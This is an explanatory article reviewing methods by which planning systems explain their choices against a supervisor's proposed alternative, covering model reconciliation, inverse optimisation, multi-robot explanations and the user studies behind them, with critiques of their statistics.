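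*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains plans by comparing them on each objective separately. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a planning model in which actions can have uncertain results, so the planner works with expected values. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a building and tries to minimise travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. The planner combines the three objectives into one cost by weighting each one.

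For each objective, the program looks for a plan that does better on that objective by a chosen amount and is otherwise as good as possible. It then fills in a template with what this alternative would gain and lose, and adds that the gain isn't worth the loss. For instance, another route might be 5 minutes shorter but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. If no plan does better on an objective, the program reports that the current value is the best possible.

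The designer has to choose how large an improvement to look for. If the improvement is too small, the alternative may be almost identical to the original plan, and the supervisor learns little from comparing them. The designer also has to define how to measure each objective. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the program reports how many places the robot would enter where it would be somewhat or very intrusive.

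Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each person received a price for every objective, such as $1 per second of travel time, and judged whether three proposed routes were the best available at those prices. Half of the routes in the study were the best available, and the robot had planned the others with different weights. Everyone saw each route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 people also saw explanations with one to three alternative routes.

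The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The article also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which is a different and much larger effect. For a typical person and question, the fitted statistical model implies these chances of a correct answer:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
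| The proposed route is the best one | 68% | 89% |
| Another route is better | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people who should have rejected a route were right slightly less than half the time. They were about as confident as people whose route was the best. The explanations therefore helped with a mistake that supervisors could easily make without noticing.

However, the task suited the method well. Participants had exact prices and could work out the total cost of any route they saw, whereas most supervisors have only a rough idea of their priorities. The control group had to imagine the alternatives, so seeing other routes may have been enough to produce the benefit, even without the explanatory sentences. The program also chose the foils, so a supervisor with a particular route in mind might not find it among them.

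### The smallest change that would make the foil best

Inverse optimisation starts from the plan the supervisor wanted and finds the smallest change to the model that would make that plan optimal.

Suppose only the survey's points can change. The foil ties for best when the north is worth exactly twice as much as the south. The smallest change that achieves this is to lower the south from 2 points to 1.5, since the alternative is to raise the north from 3 to 4. If the limits can change too, 20 more minutes of battery would be enough. So would 20 fewer units of link capacity, because the original plan would then lose its advantage. There is no natural way to compare half a point with 20 minutes, so someone has to decide which changes count and how to measure their size.

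*Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, 2021) applies the idea to routes on a map made of polygons. Each polygon has either easy or hard terrain, and a metre of hard terrain counts as eight metres of easy terrain. The user draws the route they expected, and the program finds the smallest set of polygons whose terrain would have to change for that route to be the shortest.

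Comparing the user's route with every other route at once would be slow. The faster of their two methods adds rivals one at a time:

1. It finds the shortest route on the map and puts it on a list of rivals.
2. It finds the fewest changes of terrain that make the user's route at least as short as every rival on the list.
3. It finds the shortest route on the changed map. If this is the user's route, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the new route to the list and returns to step 2.

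On a campus map with almost 5,000 points, this method answered ten questions in 0.4 to 1.6 seconds each. Solving a single optimisation problem covering the whole map took 62 to 84 seconds. A more general search, which changed one polygon at a time, took 0.2 seconds when two changes were needed and 49 minutes when 14 were. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) later used inverse optimisation for road routes, with closures, one-way streets, speed limits and congestion as the possible changes.

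There is often more than one smallest change. One question on the campus map had 22 answers, each involving 37 polygons. Brandão and colleagues tested the effect on 19 people with experience of planning algorithms, who guessed which of two routes was faster and then saw the correct answer with an explanation. Median accuracy was 80% among people who saw one smallest change each time, and about 65% both for those who saw all the smallest changes and for those who saw only the costs of the two routes. The researchers suspect that too many answers overwhelmed people, but only 12 or 13 people saw each type of explanation, so the difference could also be due to chance.

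Some of the answers made other routes harder instead of the user's route easier. This may suit a game designer who wants characters to take a certain path, but a supervisor who asks why a robot avoids the stairs learns less from hearing that it would use them if the corridor were blocked. Abstraction can't produce an answer that makes other routes harder, because it only removes restrictions.

Some routes can't be the shortest on any terrain, usually because they involve a long detour. In these cases, the program can suggest a similar route that could be the shortest and let the user confirm whether that is what they meant.

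### Choosing a method

The four methods suit different problems, and each can mislead in its own way:

| Method | What it needs | Computing time | When it names the wrong cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow prices | A linear program, solved with and without the foil | Little more than solving both problems | Choices are all-or-nothing, or the change is outside the price's range |
| Abstraction | A planner that can solve many altered models well | Minutes to hours on test problems | An unrealistic removal also closes the gap |
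| Comparison by objective | Separate measures and weights for the objectives | One more planning problem per objective | A constraint forces the trade-off, but the answer mentions only the weights |
| Inverse optimisation | A foil and a list of permitted changes | About a second for routes on a map | The real cause isn't on the list, or several changes are equally small |

The choice also depends on what the supervisor can change. A supervisor who can order bigger batteries needs to know which limit makes the foil worse, while one who sets the priorities needs to know the trade-off between objectives. Both answers are correct in the survey, and a supervisor could reasonably want both.

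All four methods can give wrong explanations if the planner searches badly. For example, removing a detail might eliminate the difference between the plans only because it makes the search easier. The supervisor would then get an explanation based on a rule that had nothing to do with the difference.

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) shows how a program could check whether a planner missed an alternative because it ran out of time. In one example, a robot had 10 seconds to plan how to reach a shelf, and a simulated user asked why it didn't pass to the left of a table. The program ran the planner again with more time and found a path close to the user's within 30 seconds. The correct explanation was therefore the time limit, not a constraint imposed by the robot or the room.

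## When the supervisor and the planner hold different models

Model restriction, minimal conflicts and abstraction all produce answers that hold in the planner's model, but the supervisor judges an answer by their own understanding of the task. Suppose a delivery robot has to take samples from a store to a laboratory, either through a corridor, which takes 4 minutes, or across a yard, which takes 9. The planner chooses the yard. If the supervisor asks "why not the corridor?", the planner can correctly answer that no plan through the corridor works. But a supervisor who walked through the corridor yesterday, and doesn't know that builders have since blocked it, will probably conclude that the planner has made a mistake.

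### Finding the fewest corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed that a planner should explain a plan by correcting the person's model of the task. Let Πₚ be the planner's model and Πₛ the supervisor's. M(π, Π) is the metric of plan π in model Π, or infinity if the plan doesn't work in that model, and M\*(Π) is again the lowest achievable metric. The planner's plan π is optimal in Πₚ but not in Πₛ. An explanation is a set E of corrections to Πₛ, all agreeing with Πₚ, such that M(π, Πₛ + E) = M\*(Πₛ + E). Once the supervisor accepts these corrections, no other plan has a better metric in their model. Model reconciliation is the search for the smallest such set.

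To find it, a program breaks both models down into single statements, such as "the corridor is open at the start" or "driving requires a charged battery". It then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from the supervisor's model and checks whether π is a best plan there.
2. If not, it changes one statement to match the planner's model and checks again. It tries all the single corrections before any pair, and all the pairs before any group of three.
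3. It stops at the first set of corrections that makes π a best plan.

Suppose the two models of the building differ in three ways. The supervisor doesn't know that builders have blocked the corridor, that the lift is out of order, or that someone has moved the robot's charging dock. The search might go like this:

| Corrections to the supervisor's model | Best route | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor | 4 |
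| The corridor is blocked | Basement | 6 |
| The lift is out of order | Corridor | 4 |
| The charging dock has moved | Corridor | 4 |
| The corridor is blocked and the lift is out of order | Yard | 9 |

The explanation consists of the two facts in the last row. It leaves out the charging dock, which has no bearing on the route.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the supervisor learns something else about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of a Fetch robot, which may topple unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A supervisor who knows none of this sees no reason for the tucking, and the smallest correction is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the supervisor later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again.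 A slightly longer explanation avoids this by stating that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it. The plan then makes sense whatever else the supervisor learns about the robot.

The search slows down quickly as the models diverge, since ten differences allow 1,024 combinations. On four block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. For most of the benchmark problems with ten differences, two or three corrections were enough. However, Chakraborti and colleagues created the "human" models by deleting random parts of the planner's, so these figures don't show how far a real supervisor's model would differ. Several explanations may also be equally small. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, people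 value some of these more than others, although they are equivalent in theory.

The method makes two strong assumptions: that the planner already has the supervisor's model, written in the same language as its own, and that the supervisor can work out the best plan as well as the planner can, so that corrections to the supervisor's model are enough to explain the plan.

Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022), in *VizXP*, tested what people do with such corrections. They avoided the first assumption by teaching 200 people a wrong model of a package delivery task. The model either lacked a rule about where aeroplanes could fly or had the package starting in a different place. The researchers kept the 170 people who both passed the attention checks and made a plan that worked in the wrong model. They then gave these people the correction, either as text alone or with diagrams of the plan.

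With the diagrams, people answered an average of 5.4 out of 7 comprehension questions correctly, compared with 4.8 with text alone. They also repaired their plans more often (70% compared with 63%), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Overall, about a third of the participants failed to repair their plan after receiving a correct explanation of the error. Some of these failures were probably slips, since 11 of those participants had answered at least six questions correctly. The rest suggest that the second assumption often fails, even for a small task with one error.

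### Refuting a stated foil

The supervisor in the corridor example asked only about the corridor, so they don't need to know about the lift. Valmeekam and colleagues designed RADAR-X to give this kind of shorter answer. It restricts the user's model so that every plan must include the user's partial plan, then searches for the fewest corrections that leave the restricted model with no plan. In the corridor example, one correction is enough.

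In the main RADAR-X example, a fire chief wants to send out both small and big engines, post on social media, and then address the media in person. The chief is unaware of two rules in the planner's model. Deploying the small engines rules out deploying the big ones, and the media will pick up the story from the post, which rules out a separate address afterward. Either rule is enough to refute the chief's proposed plan, the foil. RADAR-X took 51 seconds to compute an explanation, and returned only the rule about the post. No explanation could be shorter, but this one leaves the chief with a false belief about the engines, which may lead to another impossible request.

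If the foil is possible but costs more than the suggested plan, RADAR-X reports the difference. The chief can then insist on the foil or ask for a model reconciliation explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues chose not to argue against costlier foils by default because the chief may have preferences that the planner's metric leaves out.

They also use the foil as a hint about those preferences. A chief who asked for big engines probably still wants them after learning that the whole foil is impossible. RADAR-X can revise the plan in three ways:

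- It can look for a plan that keeps as much of the foil as possible, by adding a large penalty for each action it drops. For the fire, this plan kept the small engines and the media address, although the chief might have preferred the other two actions.
- It can show the chief each set of conflicting actions and ask which action to give up.
- It can list the largest sets of actions from the foil that fit into one plan and let the chief choose.

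The second and third ways give the chief more control, and each took about 30 seconds for this foil. Both search through subsets of the foil, so the computation can double with every action the chief adds. The chief may also see a conflict that makes no sense to them. In this case, RADAR-X would ask them to choose between small and big engines without having explained why they can't have both.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations on 35 students, who chose a delivery plan and then saw a different one from the system. The system's plan was impossible under the rules the students had read, because the researchers had withheld two pieces of information. Of the 32 students who wanted an explanation, 20 asked why the system had suggested its plan and received both pieces at once. The other 12 asked why it hadn't suggested theirs and received one piece, then the other if they wanted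 more. The article reports that 83% of people accepted the plan after the two-step explanation, compared with 42% after the single explanation.

This is weak evidence that corrections are easier to take in one at a time, though that may well be true. The students chose which question to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The figure of 42% is also impossible for a group of 20 people. Students may accept a plan without understanding it.

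### When nobody knows the supervisor's model

RADAR-X still needs the user's model in advance, which few real systems will have. Sarwar describes a partial solution from 2018, in which the program finds an explanation that works for every one of several possible models. *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) goes further by assuming that the supervisor's model is an abstraction of the planner's, meaning that it leaves out certain facts but is otherwise correct. The same kind of simplification can explain why a foil costs more.

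The supervisor's question is then evidence of what they don't know. In one example, a rover needs a battery charge above 75% to sample a rock, so the planner first sends it to the lander to recharge. Someone who asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock probably doesn't know about the charge requirement, because their foil would fail in any model that included it. An engineer who instead asks why the rover doesn't charge from its solar panels on the way evidently knows about the battery, but not that the panels are inactive. The planner needs to tell each of them only the fact they are missing.

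The program can explain why a foil fails without establishing exactly what the supervisor knows. It takes the simplest models in which the foil would still work and looks for facts that would make it fail there. Adding detail to a model can only rule out plans, so the same facts also refute the foil in every more detailed model, including the supervisor's. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that an explanation that is least demanding for the simplest models is also least demanding for the supervisor's actual model.

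On rover problems with four foils each, the shortest explanation required about 11 changes to the supervisor's model on average. Explaining everything the supervisor might not know would have required 193. Finding the shortest explanation took about three minutes, while a quicker method that picks the most useful fact at each step took 49 seconds and gave only slightly longer explanations.

Supervisors can also be mistaken, not just unaware, which makes their questions a less reliable guide to what they know. The program can allow for this by treating every fact as one the supervisor might have wrong, and by explaining in full how the facts it mentions can change. For the corridor, it would have to tell the supervisor both that the corridor is blocked and that the robot cannot clear it, so that the foil fails whatever else the supervisor believes.

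To see whether simplified explanations are easier to use, the researchers had 28 students play a box-pushing game without knowing its rules. Whenever a student made an invalid move, they saw an explanation based on either the full model or a simplified one. Students with simplified explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the others, and reported a lower workload. With 14 people in each group and no significance test, the result is only suggestive.

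*Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) deals with people who have no prior model. The program gives them a model just detailed enough to answer their question, and an example of what happens in it. Suppose a robot chef can't bake a cake because it has no whisk to mix the batter. Its full model also includes the movements of its arm and the chance that something slips, but the explanation can leave these out because the robot would fail even without them. The explanation can consist of the mixing step, the missing whisk, and an imagined attempt that fails at that step.

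Like other abstractions, the small model may make the task look easier than it is, but never harder. The researchers also want the explanation to include a note that it is a simplification.

In one study, 180 people read a dialogue in which a traveller asks why a journey can't take an hour, and then had to suggest how to speed it up. Each of six versions of the explanation was read by 30 people. Among those who answered correctly, readers of the simplest version took an average of 238 seconds, compared with 394 for readers of the full model. The researchers also point to the number of correct answers, 22 with the simplest version and 18 with the full model. But after they excluded people who ran out of time or failed a check on the instructions, the groups had 27 and 21 people, so the proportions were similar. The benefit was mainly in speed, and part of that must come from the simplest version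 being a third as long as the full one.

Readers were most often satisfied with the full model (90%, compared with 85% for the simplest version), although it took them the longest to use. An interface designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore choose the slowest explanation.

### When the supervisor is right

In model reconciliation, every correction brings the supervisor's model closer to the planner's. If the planner's model is wrong, a successful explanation replaces a true belief with a false one. Suppose the builders reopened the corridor an hour ago and nobody updated the planner's model. The supervisor who remembers an open corridor is now right, but the program would still generate an explanation that it is blocked. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person might respond by having the robot's model changed, but their method doesn't include this step.

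When an explanation mentions that the corridor is blocked, the supervisor can at least dispute that. If the planner had reported only that it found no route through the corridor, the supervisor would have had to guess which part of the model was wrong.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, added the missing step to a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The user asks why the robot can't do something, such as pick up a "greenish cup". A language model matches the user's words with the robot's records, and the program works through four checks:

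1. Is this kind of object in the robot's database?
2. Can the robot already perform the action? If so, there is no real disagreement, and it tells the user so.
3. Has the robot located such an object in the room?
4. Is an unmet precondition blocking the action? If not, the program assumes that nobody has trained the robot to do it.

The program stops at the first check that explains the problem. It needs no prior model of the user, because the question shows what the user expects.

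The user can then accept the explanation or object to it. If the robot reports that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply, "But the drawer is actually closed!" The program then overwrites that entry in the robot's model. If the dispute is over an object the robot hasn't detected, a second component looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the program adds the object to the model anyway and asks the user to steer the arm towards it. Users can't correct gaps in the robot's general knowledge, such as an unfamiliar type of object or a skill it lacks, because that usually takes an expert.

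Taking the user's word makes sense when the user is sitting in front of the drawer. A remote supervisor may be relying on memory, and a planner that accepted every objection could send the robot into a corridor that is still blocked. In that setting, it would be safer to check the disputed fact with a sensor or a person on site before replanning, and to record who changed the model and why.

### Planners without a written model

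All these methods need a written list of preconditions and effects. A trained neural network may choose good actions without one, and a simulator may show that an action fails but not why. Even if such a system represents the task internally, it is unlikely to do so in terms a supervisor would recognise. Researchers call this problem vocabulary mismatch.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, start with the supervisor's own terms, which in the video game Montezuma's Revenge might include "on a ladder" and "skull on the left". For each term, people label examples of game states, and the program trains a classifier to recognise when it applies. The supervisor then proposes a different course of action, and the program runs it in the simulator to find the first action that fails.

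To explain the failure, the program lists every term that doesn't apply in the failing state, since any of them could be the missing precondition. It then tries the same action in many similar states and crosses off any term that doesn't apply in a state where the action succeeds. If the user asks why the character doesn't walk left through the skull, the remaining term is "skull not on the left", so the program answers that the character can walk left only if no skull is in the way.

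When the foil is possible but worse, the program looks for terms that explain its cost. In a modified version of the game, the original plan costs 20, and attacking the skull costs at least 500 whenever the skull is on the left.

If the program crosses off every term, it reports that the user's vocabulary can't explain the failure. An irrelevant term that happened to apply in every successful trial will stay on the list, and this mistake is harder to notice. The program therefore estimates its confidence in each explanation and withholds those below a threshold. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the approach assumes the user's terms can roughly describe when actions work and what they cost, which may not be true in more complex environments.

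Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a simulator differently. Their method, CEMA, explains the actions of a machine that shares its surroundings with others, such as a self-driving car. In one example, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA does the following:

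1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates what might have happened from there many times, with variations in how the vehicles behave, and records whether the car changes lanes in each run.
3. It compares the runs with and without the lane change. If the car tends to arrive sooner in the runs with the change, the purpose was to save time.
4. It fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did, and ranks their actions by how strongly they are associated with it.

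The passenger learns that the car changed lanes to reach its goal sooner, and that this was faster because the other vehicle was slower and decelerating. CEMA needs only a simulator that can run forward from a given moment. In tests on simulated driving, the causes it chose agreed with experts' explanations. Participants in a user study rated its explanations at least as highly as ones written by other people. The explanations also increased their trust in self-driving cars, which is a benefit only if the cars are trustworthy.

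A passenger can also ask why the car didn't do something else, and CEMA will search the simulated runs for that action. This search is weaker than model restriction, which forces the foil to happen. If no run includes the action, CEMA has nothing to compare, and the passenger can't tell whether the action was impossible or merely unlikely.

### Why an agent's own reason is not enough

An agent built on a language model can explain its plan without ever working out what it would have done in other circumstances, so asking it is not a reliable shortcut. For example, if asked why it planned a delivery across the yard, it might reply that the corridor was blocked. This implies that it would have used the corridor if it had been clear, which the agent may never have worked out.

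Two studies suggest that language models are unreliable on this point. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain a prediction by altering the input so that they would have predicted something else. The models usually altered it enough to change the prediction, but by far more than necessary, so the alterations revealed little about what had mattered. When asked for the smallest possible alteration, the models typically changed too little, and the prediction stayed the same. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found that models sometimes struggled to produce an altered input at all, and that when they did, their predictions often disagreed with their own reasoning about it.

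Both studies are about single predictions rather than plans, and newer models may do better. But even a perfectly accurate account of why the agent chose the yard would only partly answer the supervisor's "why not the corridor?", which is also a question about the building. An agent might truthfully report that it avoided the corridor because of a note about building work, without having checked whether the robot could get past.

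To find out, someone has to work out the alternative with a planner, a simulator, or at least a second run of the agent in which it is made to use the corridor. A second run is the weakest check because it can't prove that the corridor is impassable. The language model can still put the question and the answer into words, as it does in the system that Fouilhé and colleagues built.

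## Explaining a joint plan for many units

A supervisor usually asks about one or two units, but when a plan covers a whole team, the reason for a choice may involve another unit. Suppose a plan sends a truck, a fire engine and an ambulance to respond to an earthquake. The truck clears debris from a road by minute 14, and the ambulance then takes that road to reach a casualty at minute 20. The fire engine has to fight a fire until minute 18.

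The supervisor asks why the fire engine doesn't clear the road, which would leave the truck free to deliver tents. After putting out the fire, the fire engine would need 5 minutes to reach the debris and 10 to clear it, so the road would open at minute 33. The ambulance would then reach the casualty at minute 39, 19 minutes later than planned. The fire engine and the truck might also need the only bridge at the same time, in which case one would have to wait or take a longer route.

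*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides a joint plan into the allocation (who does what), the schedule (when) and the motion plan (by which route). A change to one part can force changes to the others. In a large team, even a small foil can have dozens of side effects, and the program has to select the ones the supervisor needs to see.

### From one reassignment to a new plan

CE-MRS, short for Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Robot Systems, answers questions about the allocation. It works as follows:

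1. The supervisor asks one or more questions of the form "Why is robot r not assigned to task t?" Together, these define an alternative allocation.
2. The planner's scheduler works out new start and end times for this allocation, and its motion planner works out new routes.
3. The program checks whether the result is feasible. It is infeasible if a robot lacks a capability that its task requires, if a task would start before another that must come first, or if there is no valid route.
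4. The program lists every task that changes hands. It also computes the percentage change in the total time, in the time for each task, and in the time each robot needs for all its tasks.
5. It discards timing changes below a threshold of 10% but keeps every change in the allocation.
6. It inserts what remains into a text template, along with the relevant capabilities, requirements and speeds.

This is a narrow form of model restriction, because the scheduler takes the supervisor's allocation as fixed. If a second fire engine could take over the fire in the earthquake example, CE-MRS would not include that change unless the supervisor asked for it too. It might therefore overstate how much worse the plan would be if the first fire engine cleared the road.

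The 10% threshold can also hide important delays. A 5% delay in reaching a casualty may matter more than a 30% delay in delivering tents, but only the delay to the tents would appear in the explanation. Schneider and colleagues chose 10% by simulating many foils in their own test setting and acknowledge that other settings need a more general method.

In one example, the supervisor asks for a dump truck instead of an ambulance to clear a pile of debris. According to the explanation, which also lists both vehicles' capabilities, the supervisor's plan takes "32% more time", at 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55. The increase over 45.55 minutes is actually 39%. The printed figure matches the 17.85-minute difference divided by the average of the two times, which is 32.8%.

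On that scale, no increase can exceed 200%, so large increases look much smaller than they are. In the same explanation, clearing the debris takes "154% more time". Most readers would take this to mean about two and a half times as long, but if the program used the same formula, it means almost eight times as long. Printing the two times, as CE-MRS does for the total, avoids the problem.

The explanation also gives the speeds of the truck and the ambulance, 4 and 40 metres per second. Forty metres per second is 144 kilometres per hour, which is implausible for an ambulance in a disaster area. The correct speed was 8 metres per second. The researchers had planted the error in the planner's model, and the explanation gave the supervisor a way to notice it.

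### Changing as little of the plan as possible

CE-MRS computes two plans and then filters the differences between them. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) presents CMAoE, which instead looks for a hypothetical plan that differs little from the original. This could avoid irrelevant changes such as Jerry's useless set-up of shelf 3 in the warehouse.

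CMAoE represents a joint plan as a list of choices, such as whether unit 3 takes task 5, each with the value 1 for yes or 0 for no. Let x be the values in the original plan and x′ the values in the hypothetical one. For each choice i, the program adds a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the choice changes and 0 if it stays the same. It then imposes the foil and maximises

α·f(x′) − β·Σzᵢ

where f measures the quality of the plan, and α and β are weights. If β is much larger than α, the program changes as few choices as possible. If α is much larger, it finds the best plan that contains the foil and uses the number of changes mainly to break ties.

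The explanation is a table of what each party gains and loses. In the main example, several people share a storage room, and Alice asks why her bed isn't in it. To answer, the program puts her bed in and takes Bob's out. Alice gains 2 points and Bob loses 4, so the group is 2 points worse off.

For a fleet already at work, the plan with the fewest changes may be the more useful comparison, since a supervisor who accepts it has fewer instructions to reissue. But it can make the foil look worse than necessary. In tests with 100 questions per type of problem, the two settings gave the same quality and number of changes for 67 questions about storage, but for only 9 about vehicle routes. Zehtabi and colleagues conclude that the settings usually differ little. Yet even when they counted results within 30% of each other as matching, the settings agreed on only 189 of the 400 questions.

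A study with 207 computer science students tested the explanations, using the setting that puts quality first. The students received a solution that was deliberately bad for them, then either an explanation or the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". In the vehicle-routing task, their average desire to complain was 3.89 out of 5 before any explanation. Afterwards, it was 2.85 among those who saw the full list of changes and 3.64 among those who saw the apology. Satisfaction rose but stayed low.

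These students were like people affected by a plan, such as a driver given an inconvenient route. A supervisor has to judge whether the plan is right, and wanting to complain less doesn't help with that if the plan is wrong. CMAoE is also unsuited to finding mistakes in the planning model, because it assumes that the model is correct and that some plan satisfies the foil.

### Fixing errors and knowing when to stop

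Schneider and colleagues compared CE-MRS with CMAoE in a study of 22 people at a US university, with 11 using each method. Participants had to approve plans in which four robots (a dump truck, two fire engines and an ambulance) carried out seven tasks, such as clearing debris, rescuing people and defusing a bomb. The researchers had planted five errors (wrong capabilities, task requirements or speeds) in the problem description for four of the six scenarios.

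In each scenario, participants first judged whether the plan looked correct. If they suspected a mistake, they could propose other allocations, read the explanations and correct the description one value at a time. They finished by declaring the description correct or reporting that it still had errors they couldn't fix.

| | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first judgements of the plan | 77.3% | 69.7% |
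| Planted errors fixed | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Average number of unnecessary corrections | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Faulty scenarios that ended with an error remaining | 75% | 100% |
| Correct final judgements of the description | 18.2% | 22.7% |

People using CE-MRS fixed twice as many errors as those using CMAoE and made fewer needless changes. The advantage was clear for capabilities and task requirements, but the groups did about equally well on speeds. However, CMAoE was a weak baseline for this task, because when an error made a foil infeasible, its users saw only "Error in foil. Cannot Run", while CE-MRS users saw the actual values, including the wrong ones. The study therefore shows that displaying the relevant parts of the model helps people correct it, but not how much the comparison between the plans contributed. The article also gives the gender of 27 participants rather than 22, so at least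 one of its figures is wrong.

In the faulty scenarios, participants' final judgements were much less accurate than if they had always reported that errors remained. That answer would have been right every time with CMAoE and three times out of four with CE-MRS. The apparent reason is that participants usually believed they had fixed everything.

A person can repair an error by following a clue, such as an ambulance that travels at 144 kilometres per hour, but to know that no errors remain, they have to check every value, including those that seem fine. CE-MRS displays values only for the robots and tasks involved in a question. If the description wrongly gives a fire engine a stretcher, but the engine has no rescue to perform, the plan may look sensible. Each repair also makes the plan look more plausible, so the person has less reason to ask another question.

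Schneider and colleagues note that neither method was designed to verify a whole plan, and they call for other techniques to do that. A simple aid would be a list of the values that no explanation has shown yet, so that the supervisor knows how much of the description they have not examined.

### Showing who would refuse

Sometimes the parties to a joint plan have their own interests. *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) studies teams of people who each know how much effort a task takes them but have only a rough idea of how much it takes their colleagues. The paper's program, AITA, has the true effort figures for everyone and answers a foil by showing how the other people would respond to it.

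AITA chooses the original allocation by simulating a negotiation. The parties take turns proposing an allocation, and if anyone rejects it, the next party proposes another. The program starts from the last possible offer and works backwards, choosing the option that is least burdensome for whoever has to decide, given what would follow. Everyone would accept the resulting allocation, because nobody could get a better one by rejecting it.

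Suppose Ana asks why Ben doesn't write the report instead of her. AITA starts a new negotiation from Ana's proposal, using the true costs. If Ana underestimated how long the report would take Ben, the explanation shows that he would reject the proposal, what he would offer instead, and how the others would respond. It also shows that C(ô) ≥ C(o), where C is the cost to Ana, o is the original allocation, and ô is the allocation at the end of the new negotiation, so she would gain nothing by insisting on her proposal.

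Zahedi and colleagues tried this with 38 students in two scenarios, cooking a restaurant meal and dividing up a class project. Most students considered AITA's allocation fair, so only the minority who objected rated the explanations. On average, they rated the simulated negotiation 4 out of 5 for how convincing it was in the cooking scenario and 4.4 in the class project. A bare statement that the others would refuse scored 2.3 and 2.8. A list of everyone's costs for every allocation scored 4 and 3.4, so the negotiation was more convincing than the list only in the project, which had more tasks. In the project, the negotiation was also the hardest of the three explanations to understand. Another 40 students took part in a third scenario, where those who objected saw only the negotiation and found it moderately convincing.

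This approach suits teams of people, or a shared airspace in which several companies fly their own drones. It is less suitable for a fleet with a single owner, because a robot has no interests that would lead it to refuse a task. The supervisor of such a fleet should hear instead that the task would take longer or delay another robot. The drawback in a team of people is that each explanation reveals something about how much of a burden the work is for a colleague, who may prefer to keep that private.

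### What people ask about routes

When many units share the same space, their routes raise questions of their own. Brandão, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, interviewed four experts who worked on warehouses, mining and computer games, then sent a questionnaire to ten more. From the answers, they drew up five types of question:

| Subject of the question | Example |
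|---|---|
| The plan | Why do these units wait here for so long? |
| The metric | Why isn't this plan optimal? |
| Consistency across plans | Why is there always congestion in this area? |
| The algorithm | Why does the planner take so long on this map? |
| The design of the system | Why do I need this many units? |

Most of the foils discussed so far resemble only questions about a single plan. Someone who asks why an aisle is always congested is asking about many plans, so the program would have to solve many problems and look for what they have in common. The cause might be the building's layout, which no change to a single plan would fix.

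Several experts stressed that delays spread. One robot waits, which holds up a second, which holds up a third, and the supervisor may notice only the last. The useful explanation is then the event that started the chain, such as a robot blocking a path or driving against the flow of traffic. The experts also criticised a sample explanation for discussing only the unit in the question and leaving out the other units that the change would affect.

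That sample came from a simple program, which gives each unit a priority and searches for the lowest priority at which a unit would get the route the user expected. A supervisor might learn that unit 4 would take the short route if its priority were above 3. This form of inverse optimisation helps if the supervisor can set priorities, but it doesn't show which units would have to make way.

Most large systems use fast planners that don't guarantee the best routes, so the true explanation for a detour is often that the planner happened to give another unit precedence. Brandão and colleagues conclude that programs need to explain such planners too, although this may require many runs with different settings. Their participants were researchers and developers, who naturally think about algorithms. They suggested that engineers on the warehouse floor would also use explanations, but the study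 didn't include any of these engineers.

### Checking that routes don't collide

A supervisor who has to approve a set of routes may first want to know whether any units will collide. Drawing all the routes on one map doesn't show this, because two lines may cross even if the units reach that point at different times. *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) proposes dividing the plan into periods in which no routes touch and drawing a separate picture for each.

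Suppose one robot passes a junction at time 2 and another reaches it at time 5. A single picture of the whole plan shows their routes crossing. If the first picture ends at time 4 and the second begins at time 5, neither contains a crossing. A program can find the fewest pictures for a given plan by extending the period each picture covers until two routes would touch, then starting a new picture.

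Explaining a crowded plan may still take too many pictures. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, therefore changed the planner to favor routes that need few. They started with a common method that finds each unit's route separately and then checks for collisions. If two units would be in the same place at the same time, the planner tries barring one unit, or alternatively the other, from that place at that time, and finds a new route for the barred unit. Their version treats a crossing that would require an extra picture in much the same way.

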